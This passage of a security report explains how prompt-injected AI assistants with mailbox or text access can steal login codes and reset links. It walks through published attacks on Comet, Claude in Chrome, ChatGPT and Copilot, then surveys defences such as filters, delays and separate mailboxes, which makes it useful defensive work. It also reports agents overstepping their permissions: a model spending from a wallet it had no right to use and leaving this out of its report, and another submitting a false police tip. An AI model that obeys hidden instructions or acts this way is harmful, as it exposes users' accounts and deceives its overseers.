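Many people read their texts on a computer too. A Mac can show messages from its owner's iPhone, and Google's messaging app has a web version that the user pairs with her phone. The limits on phone apps don't apply there. If the web version is open in a browser that an AI agent controls, the agent can read a code as soon as it appears on the page.

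On a Mac, an agent could read the messages from the screen or from the disk. Protectimus' *Dutch Scientists* says that the computer stores incoming messages in a file, which malicious software only has to watch. Protectimus sells hardware that generates one-time codes, so it has an interest in making texts look unsafe. Current versions of macOS normally require the user to grant a program Full Disk Access before it can open that file. But people sometimes grant this to a desktop agent so it can work with their documents, and may not realise that the access covers their texts.

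Syncing also undermines the reason for texting a code. The code is supposed to arrive on a second device, so that someone who has taken over the owner's computer and learned her password still lacks the code. Once her texts appear on the computer, that person can get both the password and the code there, without needing the phone.

Researchers demonstrated this well before AI agents. SecurityWeek reported that Konoth, van der Veen and Bos had shown that an attacker who controlled the browser on a victim's computer could use syncing between devices to get past phone-based two-factor authentication, on both Android and iOS. They assumed malicious software in the browser, but a hijacked AI agent working in the woman's browser, with her email in one tab and her texts in another, is in a similar position. It can get into the social network account in the earlier worked example without touching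 her phone, because the account asks for an emailed link and then a texted code, and the agent can read both.

The permission that lets an agent read a user's text messages is easy to overlook. She may have paired her phone with the browser a year before she installed the agent, and she never had to give the agent separate permission to read her texts.

### How an SMS reader differs from a SIM swap

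Software that reads texts gives an attacker many of the same codes as a SIM swap, the attack that people who worry about texted codes usually have in mind. In a SIM swap, an attacker persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card that the attacker holds. The attacker then receives the victim's texts, and the victim's phone loses its connection to the network, whereas software that reads texts leaves the phone working.

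| | SIM swap | Software that reads texts |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A phone company that agrees to move the number | Control of software that can already read the texts |
| What the attacker receives | New texts and calls | New texts, and often old ones, but not calls |
| What happens to the phone | It loses service | It works as usual |
| What the victim may notice | No signal, and no texts arriving | A code that she did not request |

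A loss of signal is hard to miss for long, and it gives the victim a reason to call her phone company. An unrequested code is a much weaker warning, because people also get one when a stranger mistypes a phone number. The victim could also see the texts that Jin and colleagues intercepted by radio, because her phone still received them. The researchers suggested attacking at a time such as midnight, when the victim is less alert. An app with notification access could instead try to dismiss the notification.

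SIM swaps and software that reads messages also require different defences. A phone company can prevent some SIM swaps by checking identity more carefully before it moves a number, but those checks don't stop an assistant that the owner has allowed to read her messages. To stop the assistant, she has to withdraw its permission on the phone and unpair any computer that shows her texts. She is safer than she would be after a SIM swap only when a service reads out a code over the phone, because that code never reaches the SMS inbox.

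## Account takeovers demonstrated through AI assistants

Researchers have shown how to take over accounts at Perplexity, Slack, X and Claude.ai by hijacking an AI assistant that had access to its user's email. In all four cases, the secret arrived by email, not by text, and the assistant ran in a browser where the user was already signed in to Gmail. None of the takeovers used a read-only connector like the one the woman in the earlier examples has. How far these results apply to her depends on which of the assistant's abilities each attack needed.

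### A Perplexity account, through a comment on Reddit

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, 2025) describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser by Brave, which makes a competing browser. Comet's built-in assistant can open pages, click and type much as its user would, so it needed no mail permission to read the user's Gmail.

Brave's researchers hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit. All the user did was open the page and ask the assistant to summarise it. The assistant then took four steps:

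1. It opened her Perplexity account page and found her email address.
2. It began a new sign-in with that address, so Perplexity emailed her a one-time code.
3. It went to Gmail and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The assistant therefore triggered the message and read it, but the outsider had to redeem the code. Anyone else who saw the reply in time could also have redeemed it. The user was already signed in to Perplexity, so the assistant had no use for the code, but an attacker could use it to sign in as her on another computer.

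An outsider who knew the user's address could have done the second step without the assistant, by asking Perplexity for the code directly. The comment had to make the assistant ask because it targeted anyone who opened the page, and its writer could not know who that would be.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity put in a first fix two days later. Brave tested again the next day and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and a week later Brave published its findings and some proposed remedies. It later added a note to the post because further tests had shown that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. There is little reason to doubt the result. Although Brave was building its own browsing assistant at the time and had a commercial reason to look for faults in Comet, auditors hired by Perplexity itself found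 closely related faults.

### Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts, through one email

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes the other three takeovers, which began with a single email. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, tested an extension that lets Anthropic's assistant, Claude, see and operate the user's Chrome browser, including running small programs on the pages it visits. Like Comet, Claude could use every account the user was signed in to.

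The email looked like a friendly invitation to coffee but contained hidden instructions for Claude. The victim did not have to open it. When she asked Claude to summarise her latest emails, Claude read the hidden text and treated it as part of her request. Claude then ran a program that the researchers had written and disguised as something routine. The program watched her Gmail for whichever authentication message the researchers wanted, while Claude gave her the summary.

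Zenity Labs' *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* explains who did what at each service, and the division of labour was different each time.

**Slack**, a workplace chat service, lets people sign in with an emailed code instead of a password. The researchers ran a second copy of Claude on their own server and had it request a code for the victim's address. It got past a check on the sign-in page meant to block automated programs. The program in the victim's browser then took the code from Gmail and sent it to the researchers, who could enter it on any computer. The second copy saved labour but wasn't necessary, since a person could have filled in the form by hand.

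**X.** The program in the victim's browser requested a password reset and found the emailed code. The researchers used the code to set a new password and received a signed-in session, which let them post under her name. This takeover is easier to notice than the one at Slack, because the victim's old password no longer works.

Anthropic's own website, Claude.ai, signs people in through an emailed link. The program requested the link, took the secret out of the email and submitted it, all inside the victim's browser and without anyone clicking anything. Zenity reports that this gave the attacker a signed-in session on the victim's account.

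Zenity considers the Claude.ai takeover the most damaging. The account holds the victim's past conversations, uploaded files and connectors, which might include Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and the software site GitHub. In an account access graph, it would link to every service she has connected. If she has connected Gmail, an attacker in the account no longer needs her browser, because he can ask Claude what emails have arrived.

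In the Slack attack, the program found the code without opening Slack's email. The code was visible in a list of new mail that shows only the sender, subject and a short summary of each message. An assistant with a header-only permission that hides the full text but shows subjects and previews could therefore have read the same code.

The attack also worked in Claude in Chrome's mode that asks before acting. Claude normally shows the user a plan listing the websites it wants to use, but running a program on a page did not require the user's approval. In the same mode, the researchers' email led Claude to add a victim's Google Drive to an innocent-looking plan for reading and organising. Once she approved the plan, the program shared all her Drive files with an account the researchers controlled. Changing her passwords afterwards would not have undone the sharing.

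Zenity reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. It sent a second report, covering the account takeovers, on 12 January 2026, which HackerOne closed the next day as a duplicate. On 27 January the first report was closed as "informative", a label for reports that are useful but need no immediate fix, and Anthropic said the second did not qualify for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August 2026 that the findings were still unpatched.

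The label does not mean that the attack failed, since Anthropic may see prompt injection as a known limit of browsing assistants rather than a bug in one product. If Zenity is right that the weaknesses persisted, users of the extension were exposed for more than seven months after the first report.

Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference. Some makers issued patches, while others said the behaviour was intended. Perplexity blocked its assistant from reading files on the user's computer, but Zenity got round the fix twice. OpenAI acknowledged a report about its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which it was due to shut down that August. SecurityWeek explains that the Atlas attack had no easy patch because it relied on the browser's basic ability to read content on one site and act on another.

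In one attack on Comet, a calendar invitation with hidden instructions led the assistant to the victim's password manager, 1Password, which she had left unlocked. The attacker obtained every password in it and locked her out, without needing her inbox. When an assistant works in someone's everyday browser, the mailbox is therefore only one of several routes to account takeover, and it may not be the quickest.

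### Mail that leaked without a takeover

Several other teams extracted email through an assistant but did not go on to take over an account. Their work provides little information about triggering or redeeming login codes and reset links, but it is useful because some of the assistants were much closer to having only read access.

At Perplexity's request, the security consultancy Trail of Bits tested Comet in April 2025, before its launch. Its report, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, describes five working attacks built from four techniques. The auditors disguised their instructions as guidance for summarising a page, as security checks, as system messages or as messages from the user. In every attack, the user asked for a summary of a page that the auditors controlled, and the assistant opened the user's Gmail and sent what it found to their server. The auditors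 did not request a password reset email, but the assistant would also have sent any that was in view.

The assistant did recognise some tricks. In one attack, tiny changes in wording determined whether it obeyed the message or correctly dismissed it as fraud. Such tests are therefore hard to interpret, because an assistant that resists one version may fall for another.

Perplexity's head of security said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". About three months after the audit, Brave reported an attack of its own that followed the same pattern, in which summarizing a page led the assistant to Gmail. Perplexity may well have fixed everything the auditors found, but the assistant still took instructions from the pages it read, which was the underlying weakness.

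Comet could read mail because it controlled a browser. ChatGPT's Gmail connector is more like the woman's assistant, and Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, published an attack on it on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a sealed-off workspace without direct internet access. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains how the researchers still got data out. Different customers' containers could all reach the same internal store of software packages, and each could leave notes there that the others could read.

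The attack could start only after the victim used a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker. That text directed ChatGPT to further instructions in the store. ChatGPT then fetched the victim's mail through her Gmail connector and left it in the store, where the attacker's own session could collect it. All of this happened during one ordinary reply, which also answered her question.

eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* says that this channel was gone by the time Check Point finished its report, and that OpenAI confirmed it had retired the internal system involved. The article also quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

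The isolated reader described earlier in this report seemed safe because it had no way to send a secret out. ChatGPT's containers were supposed to be isolated in this way, but two of them could still exchange a stranger's email. People who connect a mailbox to a commercial assistant can't check for a fault like this, so they have to trust that the isolation works.

Of the assistants in these tests, Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search came closest to only reading data. It searches an employee's mail, calendar and company files and displays an answer. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis used it to steal the subject line of an email. They put their instructions in a link to Microsoft's own website. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched her mailbox and wrote a reply containing an image whose address included the subject line.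 Her browser tried to load the image, and the request reached the attacker's server through Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

The data leaves by the same route as in the earlier timeline, where loading an image in the woman's chat window leaked her reset link. In Taler's example, the stolen subject line contains a six-digit security code, so a code in a subject line is at risk even when an attacker can get nothing else.

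Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated it critical, though the numerical scores were more moderate. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) lists scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

Taler says the flaw enables account takeover, which is plausible, but the example stops before anyone requests or uses a code. Timing would also be a problem for the attacker, because the theft happens when the victim chooses to click. A code he requested an hour earlier would probably have expired, and one he requested after the click would arrive too late to be stolen.

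Zenity found that a malicious link could create a new agent inside an employee's ChatGPT account, with access to the mail and other applications the employee had already connected. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* says the agent could harvest credentials and authentication codes and keep working long after the click. An attacker could then have requested a code at any time and had the agent collect it when it arrived. Zenity presents this as a capability, which is weaker evidence than a completed takeover. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the feature that made the link work and detected no abuse.

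ChatGPT had leaked mail before. Fox News' *AI flaw leaked Gmail data before OpenAI patch* reports that in June 2025 the security company Radware found a way to steal Gmail data through ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, using an invisible prompt that required no click. OpenAI patched it in early August. In September a Radware researcher reported another technique, which worked on Gmail and Outlook among other services, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI has fixed each of these flaws after hearing about it, but researchers kept finding new ones over 15 months, and an owner who left her mailbox connected throughout was exposed to all of them.

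Detection can also come too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with hidden code to a mailbox connected to Manus, another AI agent. Manus warned its user that the email was suspicious, but only after running the code. The code was a harmless test program, and the flaw has since been patched. A thief can copy a one-time passcode in moments, so a later warning is little help unless the user can cancel the sign-in.

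### What an assistant limited to reading would have needed

The table shows who carried out each step in the main demonstrations, and how the mail or the secret got out.

| What the attack reached | Trigger | Read | Redeem | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity account, through Comet | Assistant | Assistant | Left to the outsider | A public comment |
| Slack account, through Claude in Chrome | Outsider | Program in the victim's browser | Outsider | A web request |
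| X account, through Claude in Chrome | Program in the victim's browser | The same program | Outsider | A web request |
| Claude.ai account, through Claude in Chrome | Program in the victim's browser | The same program | The same program | Not needed to redeem the secret |
| Gmail messages, through Comet | Nobody | Assistant | Nobody | A web request |
| Gmail messages, through ChatGPT | Nobody | Assistant | Nobody | A shared internal store |
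| An email's subject line, through Copilot | Nobody | Assistant | Nobody | An image address |

In all four takeovers the attackers only read the mailbox. They did not need to send messages, delete anything or change settings, so the attacks could have worked even if Gmail had limited the assistant to reading. Refusing an assistant permission to send mail protects against a forwarded reset link, but not against the attacks Brave and Zenity demonstrated.

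The Slack case is the best evidence that read access to an inbox can be enough for an account takeover. The outsider both requested the code and used it. The victim's side provided only a view of her inbox and a way to pass on the six characters. A hijacked assistant with a read-only connector and any way to send the code out could have done the same. This is the third row of the four-case table in the section on the steps of a takeover.

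However, permission to read mail does not let an assistant send the messages outside its conversation. Comet could do so because it had a signed-in Reddit account, and Claude could because it was able to run a program that contacted any server. The Claude.ai takeover also required the program to submit the secret from the victim's browser.

The attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot fill part of the gap by showing that mail can leave assistants through channels their makers did not intend, but nobody in those tests used a stolen code. Published work has shown a search tool leaking a code and, separately, an outsider signing in with an emailed code. No published demonstration combines the two steps into a takeover through a read-only assistant. There is no obvious technical reason why they would not work together while such a leak is open, though the attack would sometimes fail because the code had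 expired or the assistant had ignored the attacker's instructions.

In these demonstrations, the emailed secret was enough to get in, whether at sign-in (Perplexity, Slack and Claude.ai) or through a password reset (X). Many accounts require more, as most of the sites that Wang and colleagues tested did once the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Zenity's conclusion that "any service that uses email-based authentication is vulnerable" is therefore too broad.

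The Claude.ai takeover supports the earlier doubt about risk checks, because the sign-in came from the victim's own browser and so there was less unusual activity for such a check to detect. Claude.ai's sign-in also uses a service that scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot, and that service let the program through.

These demonstrations don't show how often an attack would succeed against an ordinary user. Researchers can adjust their instructions until an attack works, and they publish the attempts that succeed. The trials by Wu and colleagues are a better guide to frequency, although they measured hijacking rather than account takeover.

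### Agents that use credentials without an attacker

An assistant might also use a code without an outsider telling it to. If the woman asked an agent with a full browser to reorder something from the shop, it could reset her password to get past the sign-in page.

There seems to be no documented instance of an agent using an emailed code that its user had not asked it to use. The only public account that closely resembles this is a second-hand report that Meta's Hatch changed a user's password. Bhargava told Tom's Guide that agents are already resetting passwords and taking other actions that users did not expect, but he named no case.

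Agents have used other people's credentials to complete tasks in documented cases. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model working on a cryptocurrency trading app needed tokens to pay the fees on a test network. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model first tried to get free tokens. When that failed, it paid with tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use.

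Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes how the model wrote a script to work out wallet addresses from publicly known recovery phrases, the strings of words that restore access to a wallet. The script produced 362 addresses, and the model found one with enough money in it. In its reasoning, the model considered whether using the money was ethical, then dismissed the concern on the grounds that the tokens were worthless and the wallet effectively abandoned. Its final report did not mention where the funds had come from. OpenAI concluded that a model may decide for itself how much harm an action would do, then go ahead without the owner's consent.

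The tokens had little or no real value, so the harm was slight. But the case resembles a password reset, because a recovery phrase, like a reset link, works for whoever holds it. The model got the phrase without bypassing any security controls, but no one had told it that it could use the phrase. An agent that finds a reset link in a mailbox it is allowed to read could likewise reason that the user would surely want the task done.

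OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident in July. Lacsina reports in *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident* that an experimental agent had used exposed credentials to get into additional online accounts.

Tests by the identity company Okta suggest that agents can also expose the credentials they hold. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, with several language models. In one test, they asked it to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an imaginary pie business. The agent needed to enter an email address, but it entered its whole store of credentials, including passwords and access tokens. That test used a model without the usual safety training, so it is a poor guide to commercial assistants.

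In another Okta test, the agent was asked for the token that renewed its access to a test Gmail account. It supplied the token in a chat, then warned that this was unsafe and that the token should be replaced. Anyone with such a token and the details of the app it belongs to can read the mailbox without going through the assistant, so an attacker could wait for a reset email without having to hijack anything. Okta has an interest in these results because it sells products for controlling what agents can access, but the warning came from the agent itself.

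In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had overstepped in a different way during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* describes a case in which a Claude model used a Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not explicitly tell it not to submit forms. An owner who tells her assistant not to send email or buy anything leaves the same kind of gap, because neither rule mentions resetting a password.

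SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January 2026 during a test of hacking skills. Because of that setting, the incident is weaker evidence of how an assistant would behave while doing someone's shopping.

In one known case, an AI agent signed in with a one-time code during an authorised security test. *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the agent, built by the company Reflectiz, got past an insurer's live login. The agent had the code sent to its own inbox instead of reading anyone else's. The fault was therefore in the insurer's website, and customers would have been exposed to it even if they had given no assistant access to their mailboxes.

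The companies often found out late. OpenAI discovered the wallet incident on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, and the Philadelphia police complained that two months passed before they learned of the false tip. Both companies keep records of what their models do in training and testing, and have staff who can search them. Someone using an agent at home would probably learn about an unwanted password reset from the shop's notice, or when her old password stopped working.

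These incidents make it plausible that an agent would use a reset link to get past a sign-in page. They don't show how likely that is in a commercial product, because the wallet model was an internal research model in training and the other incidents came mostly from tests in which agents had unusual freedom.

### Whether anyone has lost an account this way

There seems to be no public report of a real victim whose account was taken over through an AI assistant that read their messages. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents with hidden instructions, but this does not show that the tools have worked on anyone.

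The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. If an attacker uses a valid code, the service records an ordinary sign-in or password reset and cannot tell that an assistant was involved. The account's owner may suspect a weak password or a break-in to her mailbox, but she has little reason to suspect the assistant, particularly if it gave her a normal summary that morning.

Attackers have taken over real accounts through a different kind of AI system, a service's own support assistant. Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026), a repost and not a strong source, says that in June 2026 attackers tricked Meta's AI support into giving them access to some of Instagram's largest accounts. The assistant could apparently grant account access on its own, and the owners' inboxes played no known part. The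 incident is similar to the failures of the lenient support desks that Amft and colleagues tested, except that the support agent was software instead of a person.

The best evidence of what criminals do once they can read a mailbox is older and concerns human intruders. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, published by Google in 2014, studied people who broke into accounts by hand, usually with passwords obtained by phishing. They entered about a fifth of the accounts within 30 minutes of getting the password. They typically spent more than 20 minutes in accounts they thought worth exploiting, searching for details of the owner's bank and other accounts and writing to the owner's contacts to ask for money. They often changed the password to keep the owner out.

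An intruder who hijacked a read-only assistant could search the owner's mailbox, but he could not write to her friends from her address or lock her out. He therefore could not commit some of the frauds that made a stolen mailbox profitable in 2014, and taking over her other accounts would be one of the main uses left. The number of mailboxes within reach is also growing. A 2026 survey by Menlo, quoted by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given an AI agent access to their email, more than for any other kind of account it listed.

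## Keeping reset links and codes away from the assistant

All four account takeovers in the previous section depended on software in the owner's browser reading a secret while it was still valid. An owner can try to keep messages containing such secrets from her assistant, or let them through only after the secrets have expired. If that fails, she can try to stop the assistant from passing on what it has read. Each approach makes the assistant less useful to her, and some exist only as designs.

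### A second lock on reset emails

After surveying 239 websites, Li and colleagues proposed a defence called Secure Email Account Recovery (SEAR). Under SEAR, the mail provider requires a second proof of identity before anyone can open a reset email, but not for other mail. They designed it to stop an intruder who had stolen the mailbox password. It should also keep reset emails from an assistant with permission to read mail, because the assistant lacks the second proof too.

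For the woman's shop account, it would work like this:

1. She asks the shop for a reset. The shop writes its usual email and adds a header, "Recover:1", to mark it as a recovery message.
2. The shop signs the email using DKIM, a standard that lets a mail provider check which domain sent a message and whether anyone has altered it.
3. Her mail provider checks the signature, removes the reset link, stores it on its own server and puts a placeholder link in the email.
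4. She opens the placeholder and gives the second proof, such as a code texted to her phone. The provider then shows her the real link.

SEAR needs the placeholder because IMAP cannot lock a single message. Once a mail program has downloaded the reset link, the provider can no longer protect it. An assistant that fetched the email would get only the placeholder.

Li and colleagues checked the design with AVISPA, a program that searches security protocols for possible attacks, and found none by an intruder who had the mailbox password but not the second proof. They also built the provider's part into Postfix, a widely used mail server, and compared 10,000 recovery emails with 10,000 ordinary ones. The recovery emails took 8.1% more processor time, and the placeholder added 1.16% to the size of an average email. In seven of the researchers' own mailboxes, about 0.3% to 0.5% of messages were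 for password recovery, so the extra work for a provider would be small. But the prototype did not include the second proof, and the researchers did not test the system with users.

SEAR would rarely inconvenience the owner, since few people reset passwords often. Its main weakness is that the website and the mail provider must both adopt it, and no large provider appears to have done so. If either has not adopted it, the reset link arrives unprotected, as before. Websites would also have to label sign-in links and codes, not only password resets. The second proof must be something the assistant cannot reach, because an assistant that can see the owner's texts on her computer could supply a texted code.

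The label might be useful even without the second proof. A mail provider could withhold labelled messages from outside apps, which would create the restricted permission that neither Google nor Microsoft now offers.

### Filters between the mailbox and the assistant

Without a label, a filter has to recognise authentication messages by their senders and wording. *AgentCloak*, by ryanfren, describes a filter that people can use today. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the assistant and the mailbox, and it keeps the owner's mail credentials and gives the assistant a separate key. By default it withholds emails whose subjects match any of 34 patterns for password resets, codes and login alerts. It also blocks mail from security-related senders, and the assistant cannot change the settings.

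This filter also blocks useful mail. By default, it blocks bank statements and payment confirmations, so the woman's summary would leave out some bills. It also blocks login alerts, which could warn her of a takeover, so she would have to look for them in her mailbox. She must also trust whoever runs the proxy, which is easier if she runs it herself than if she uses the hosted version.

Some assistants have simpler controls. Sensbot's *Email Processing Filters* lets users skip messages from chosen senders or with subjects that start with chosen words. The subject filter would miss "481920 is your sign-in code" because the first word changes every time. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes a stricter control for business customers, which lets administrators limit mail searches to approved senders. If the shop were not on the list, ChatGPT could not find its reset email. It also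 could not find a stranger's email with hidden instructions, but it would miss a new customer's first enquiry too.

No large mail provider or assistant seems to offer a filter specifically for reset links and codes. Anthropic mentions none on its help page for Claude's Gmail connector, and the control Google plans for Workspace apparently requires someone to designate which emails it covers.

Nylas' *Extract OTP and 2FA codes from email* describes a code-finding tool from the company, which connects programs to mailboxes. The tool looks for six-digit numbers and checks the sender. If an email contains several numbers, the tool picks the one closest to a phrase such as "verification code". A filter that used the same rules to keep codes from the assistant would miss a code containing letters, or a sign-in link with no code beside it.

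### Why a small miss rate matters

Suppose a filter misses the reset emails of a fraction *m* of all services, and the woman has accounts at *n* of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that the filter catches every service's email is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a miss rate of 2% and 50 services, the chance that the filter misses at least one service is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. The outsider doesn't have to know which one, because he can request a reset from each service and have the hijacked assistant report whatever it can see.

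| Miss rate | 10 services | 50 services | 100 services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To keep the chance of a gap to about 5% with 50 accounts, the filter could miss only one service in a thousand.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent. Many websites use the same sign-in companies and similar templates, so a filter that misses one of their emails may miss the others. If all 50 services sent identical emails, the filter would catch all of them or none, and the chance of missing any would be 2%. The average number of missed services per inbox is one (50 × 2%) whether the misses are independent or the emails are identical, but with identical emails all the misses fall on a few owners.

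The formula also assumes that a filter treats a service's emails the same way every time, as fixed patterns do. A filter that uses a language model may classify the same email differently from one time to the next. The outsider could then request several resets from one service, and *n* would be the number of emails instead of the number of services.

The chance of a takeover is lower than the 64% chance of a gap. The missed email must come from a service that requires nothing beyond the emailed link or code, and the outsider still has to hijack the assistant and get that link or code out.

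### Delaying the assistant's mail

A proxy can hold back all mail until any codes in it have expired, so it does not have to recognise them. Android already delays some texts this way, but no product seems to do it for email. The proxy has to enforce the delay because, if the assistant were only told to ignore recent messages, hidden instructions could get it to read them.

According to Nylas' *Extract an OTP or 2FA code from an agent inbox*, most services expire codes within 5 to 15 minutes. Links often last longer. The table shows how long a code or link would keep working after the assistant first saw it.

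| Secret | 30-minute delay | 3-hour delay | 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that lasts 15 minutes | Expired | Expired | Expired |
| Link that lasts 1 hour | 30 minutes | Expired | Expired |
| Link that lasts 24 hours | 23.5 hours | 21 hours | Expired |
| Temporary password that lasts a week | Almost a week | Almost a week | 6 days |

A half-hour delay therefore stops most codes and disrupts little. The woman's morning summary would leave out only the latest messages, though the assistant could no longer fetch a code when she wanted one. Stopping links requires a delay of about a day, which disrupts much more. The assistant could not tell her that someone had moved that morning's meeting, or start a task when a message arrived.

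The proxy could reduce this drawback by immediately passing on mail from people she has written to and delaying everything else. Reset links would usually still be delayed, because few people write to the addresses that send them. But delaying mail doesn't protect the backup codes and passport scans already in her mailbox, or a reset link like rosegal.com's that works for months.

### Isolating the reader

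The isolated agent that Fowler describes may see a live reset link, but it lacks the third part of the lethal trifecta, a way to send the link out. It can only write drafts, and a person decides what to send.

A code could now leak through that person. A hijacked agent could draft a polite reply to the outsider that includes the woman's code as a "reference number", and she would have to notice the problem before sending it.

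The agent also loses many of the abilities people want it for. It cannot check whether a flight is late or accept an invitation, and the user has to send every reply, even when away.

Complete isolation is hard to arrange when the language model runs on a company's servers, because the mail has to go there and the owner depends on the company to block the other ways data could leave. OpenAI had failed to do this for ChatGPT's containers. The owner can avoid this dependence by running the model on her own computer, provided that a separate program downloads the mail. OpenAI offers a weaker form of isolation. Some sources that users connect to ChatGPT restrict its access to the web, but where web search is available, information from the conversation may shape the searches.

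### Separate mailboxes

The woman could instead have her recovery messages sent to a mailbox the assistant cannot read. She would register the new address with her bank, her main mail account and any other service where losing her account would do serious harm. The assistant could then read everything in her main mailbox without receiving those services' reset links, and she would not have to rely on a filter to recognise them.

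Changing the address at each service is tedious, and she has to check the new mailbox for security notices. The separation fails if the new mailbox forwards its mail to the main one or uses the main one as its recovery address, as her old mailbox did in the example with six accounts. It also fails if she later connects both mailboxes to the same assistant.

Users can also give the agent its own inbox. Nylas (2026) introduced Agent Accounts in April for agents that need "their own identity instead of access to a human's inbox". *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) discusses a similar service, MachineMail, whose inboxes let agents sign up for websites and receive codes. An outsider who hijacks such an agent can get into the accounts registered to its address, but not into its owner's bank account.

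Strangers can write to these inboxes too. MachineMail scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. Neely considers this an admission of how exposed the inbox is. An agent with its own address also cannot summarise its owner's mail unless the owner forwards it.

Agents need these inboxes partly because companies now sell code reading as a feature. Barraclough's *Why AI Agents Need Email Addresses* describes one Nylas command that copies the latest code to the clipboard and another that checks for new codes every ten seconds. Emails usually become searchable within one to five seconds of arriving, so expiry times do little to hinder such an agent. Barraclough also shows how an agent that has lost access to a service can find the reset email and get back in. The agent does this for its owner's convenience, but an outsider would follow the same steps of triggering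 a reset, reading the email and redeeming the link or code.

Barraclough recommends a dedicated account for this work instead of a personal inbox, but the commands work on both, and the software does not restrict which emails an agent may read. He leaves that restriction to the "agent's decision layer", which hidden instructions subvert.

H Company, which supplies tools for building agents, offers a narrower design in which a separate helper can search the inbox and return only the code or link the agent needs. The agent cannot look through the rest of the mailbox. However, a hijacked agent might ask for a code just after an outsider has requested a reset, and the helper would have to recognise the reset code and withhold it. The tool's default setting is safer because it prompts a person to enter the code, who may question why the agent wants it.

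### Approving what the assistant sends or reads

By default, Claude prompts the user before sending a message, which gives the user a chance to refuse to forward a reset link. The prompt does not cover cases where one leaks through an image address or a link the user clicks.

A prompt before the assistant reads mail comes earlier in the attack, but the user is less likely to refuse it than a later one. If she has asked for a summary of her new mail, the assistant has to read it, so she will press "Allow" whether or not a reset email is among the messages. The prompt would help more if it identified the reset email, because she might then notice that she hadn't requested a reset.

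| When the assistant asks | What refusing would stop | What stays open if she approves only ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending mail | A forwarded link or code | Image addresses, web requests and posts on other sites |
| Before any change or outside request | Those routes too, if the product recognises them | Links she clicks herself, and leaks the maker doesn't know about |
| Before reading mail | The secret reaching the assistant | Every way out, once she has let it read |

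OpenAI lets administrators restrict outgoing mail to approved domains, a limit that does not depend on anyone reading a prompt.

Some security products treat reading codes as harmless. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for agents' tools, describes read operations as "generally safe to allow without restrictions" in its catalogue entry for a tool that reads verification emails, though the entry adds that uncontrolled reading can leak sensitive information. For a similar tool that extracts codes, PolicyLayer suggests a policy with no limits. This overlooks the risk that someone else can use the code to change the account. Such a policy would make sense if the only danger were that the agent itself might change something.

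Nylas' *Prevent prompt injection in email agents* recommends giving an agent tools to read and draft mail but none to send it. If injected instructions make the agent write a reply, the reply stays a draft until a person sends or deletes it. This is a stronger safeguard than a prompt telling the agent not to send mail, because the agent has no sending function to misuse. However, the maker of a commercial assistant can add one, as Anthropic did with Claude.

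In their account of the attack on Comet, Chaikin and Sahib proposed four defences for Brave and other browser makers:

- The browser should keep the user's instructions separate from the contents of web pages, and always treat the contents as untrusted.
- It should check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for.
- It should require the user's involvement in sensitive actions, such as sending an email.
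- It should keep browsing by an agent separate from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as possible.

The second and fourth measures would probably have stopped that attack. The user had asked for a summary of a Reddit page, so the agent had no reason to open Gmail, and an agent in a separate browser would not have been signed in to it. Requiring confirmation before sending email would not have been enough, because the agent posted the code in a Reddit comment.

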